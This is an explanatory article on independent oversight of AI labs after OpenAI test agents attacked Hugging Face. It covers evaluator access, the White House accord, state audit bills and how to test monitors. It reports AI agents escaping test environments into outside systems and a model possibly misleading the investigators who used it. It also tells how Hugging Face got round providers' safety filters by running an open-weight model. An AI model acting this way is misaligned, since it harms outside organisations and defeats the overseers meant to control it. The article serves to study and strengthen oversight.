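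OpenAI recommends auto-review to customers, which suggests that they can decline it. Declining avoids some interruptions, but the business may not know what the reviewer would have caught. If it accepts, it relies on a reviewer that OpenAI supplies, so OpenAI's mistakes about what is dangerous could affect both the agent and its monitor.

Customers have less choice about other safeguards. In standard customer deployments, OpenAI runs systems that detect potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks and block them before they reach the model. Hugging Face ran into similar filters when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models from several providers. It had to submit thousands of the attacker's commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from one carrying it out. They wrongly blocked its requests when it was in a hurry.

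Hugging Face got round the problem by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a customer who objects to a developer's monitor can switch to one and then has only the monitoring it sets up for itself. Hugging Face had a good reason to do this, but a criminal could do the same. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need one. It did not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards.

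### Outsiders inside the laboratory

In August, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack at its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. The three took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They read complete transcripts and questioned nine researchers. They could not run the main model involved, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Fortune (2026) reported questions about why OpenAI had limited the scope and given the investigators only six days on site.

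The visit was originally planned for two days. The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI twice invited them back and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some they had already seen. They substantially expanded and revised their report each time. If OpenAI had not invited them back, the public would have received a less complete account, and the investigators might not have known what was missing.

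Nobody could read that much text in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had sometimes misled them deliberately.

Anthropic has also had incidents in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

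The first firm Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An evaluator in this position could lose much more than an evaluation contract if it published something damaging. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

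On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received employee-level access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the researchers have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, although Anthropic may require the removal of information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

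OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or work internally. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect it. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

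Another, more restrictive term bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. In the Hugging Face case, a log might show that an alert arrived on 27 June, but only the people on call could fully explain why they let the run continue. Zvi praises the choice of evaluators and is glad that OpenAI signed the agreements, but he thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

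Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, an evaluator working inside OpenAI may learn less from the employees there than the written terms suggest.

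### The White House accord and the state bills

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", so the company selects its own auditor. The accord does not specify who would pay the auditors, what they could see or whom they would report to. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord.

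None of these arrangements, as the companies and the press have described them, lets an outsider stop a test or a training run. METR's strongest power at Anthropic is to publish. Publication can embarrass a company into changing its practices, but it comes too late to help the owner of a system that an agent is already attacking.

State laws could make some outside checks compulsory. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Before the attack on Hugging Face, such an audit might have found that OpenAI was monitoring its coding agents more closely than its test agents, though an annual audit could not have stopped the attack itself, which lasted three days.

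California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. A 2025 version of SB 813, another Californian bill, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Although the state would have approved the certifiers, a developer could still have looked for the most lenient one.

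### Access, speed and secrecy

The developers have a good case for running the monitors themselves. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records for incidents like the Medicare breach, and spends more than $500,000 a day on the search. At that rate, a year of searching would cost more than $180 million, which few nonprofits could afford. Anthropic has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. If each of METR's six researchers read 50 transcripts every working day, together they would read about 75,000 in a year, less than 0.1% of the number Anthropic has searched.

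In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, but he would still rather have them there than not.

Six evaluators could do more by testing the monitor than by repeating its work. They could secretly insert 100 recordings of known misbehaviour into the stream the monitor reads. If it raised 90 alarms and staff paused only 30 of the runs, the evaluators would know that the company should first change how its staff respond. Wijk and colleagues could not have examined this at OpenAI, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their scope.

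Developers can also act faster than an outside body, which would first have to understand what the agents were doing. Staff who control the computers can end a run in minutes. This is a reason to let the developer stop its agents without asking anyone, but it does not require giving only the developer that power.

Anthropic says that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive. An exact account of how an agent got past a monitor could indeed help someone else do the same, but the danger comes mostly from publishing it. A company can show an evaluator the full account and agree beforehand on what the evaluator will leave out of its public report, as Anthropic has largely done with METR.

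The case for independent monitors rests mainly on what the laboratories decided after they had the information. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, and it knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told the government. Its staff may have acted in good faith both times, but they worked for a company that wanted its test results and had to consider its reputation.

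Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station examiners permanently on site. Regulators assign those examiners, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If METR's researchers had been at OpenAI on the same terms on 27 June, they could have seen the alert and asked the staff on call why the test was still running. They could later have published the answer, but the staff would still have decided whether to stop the test.
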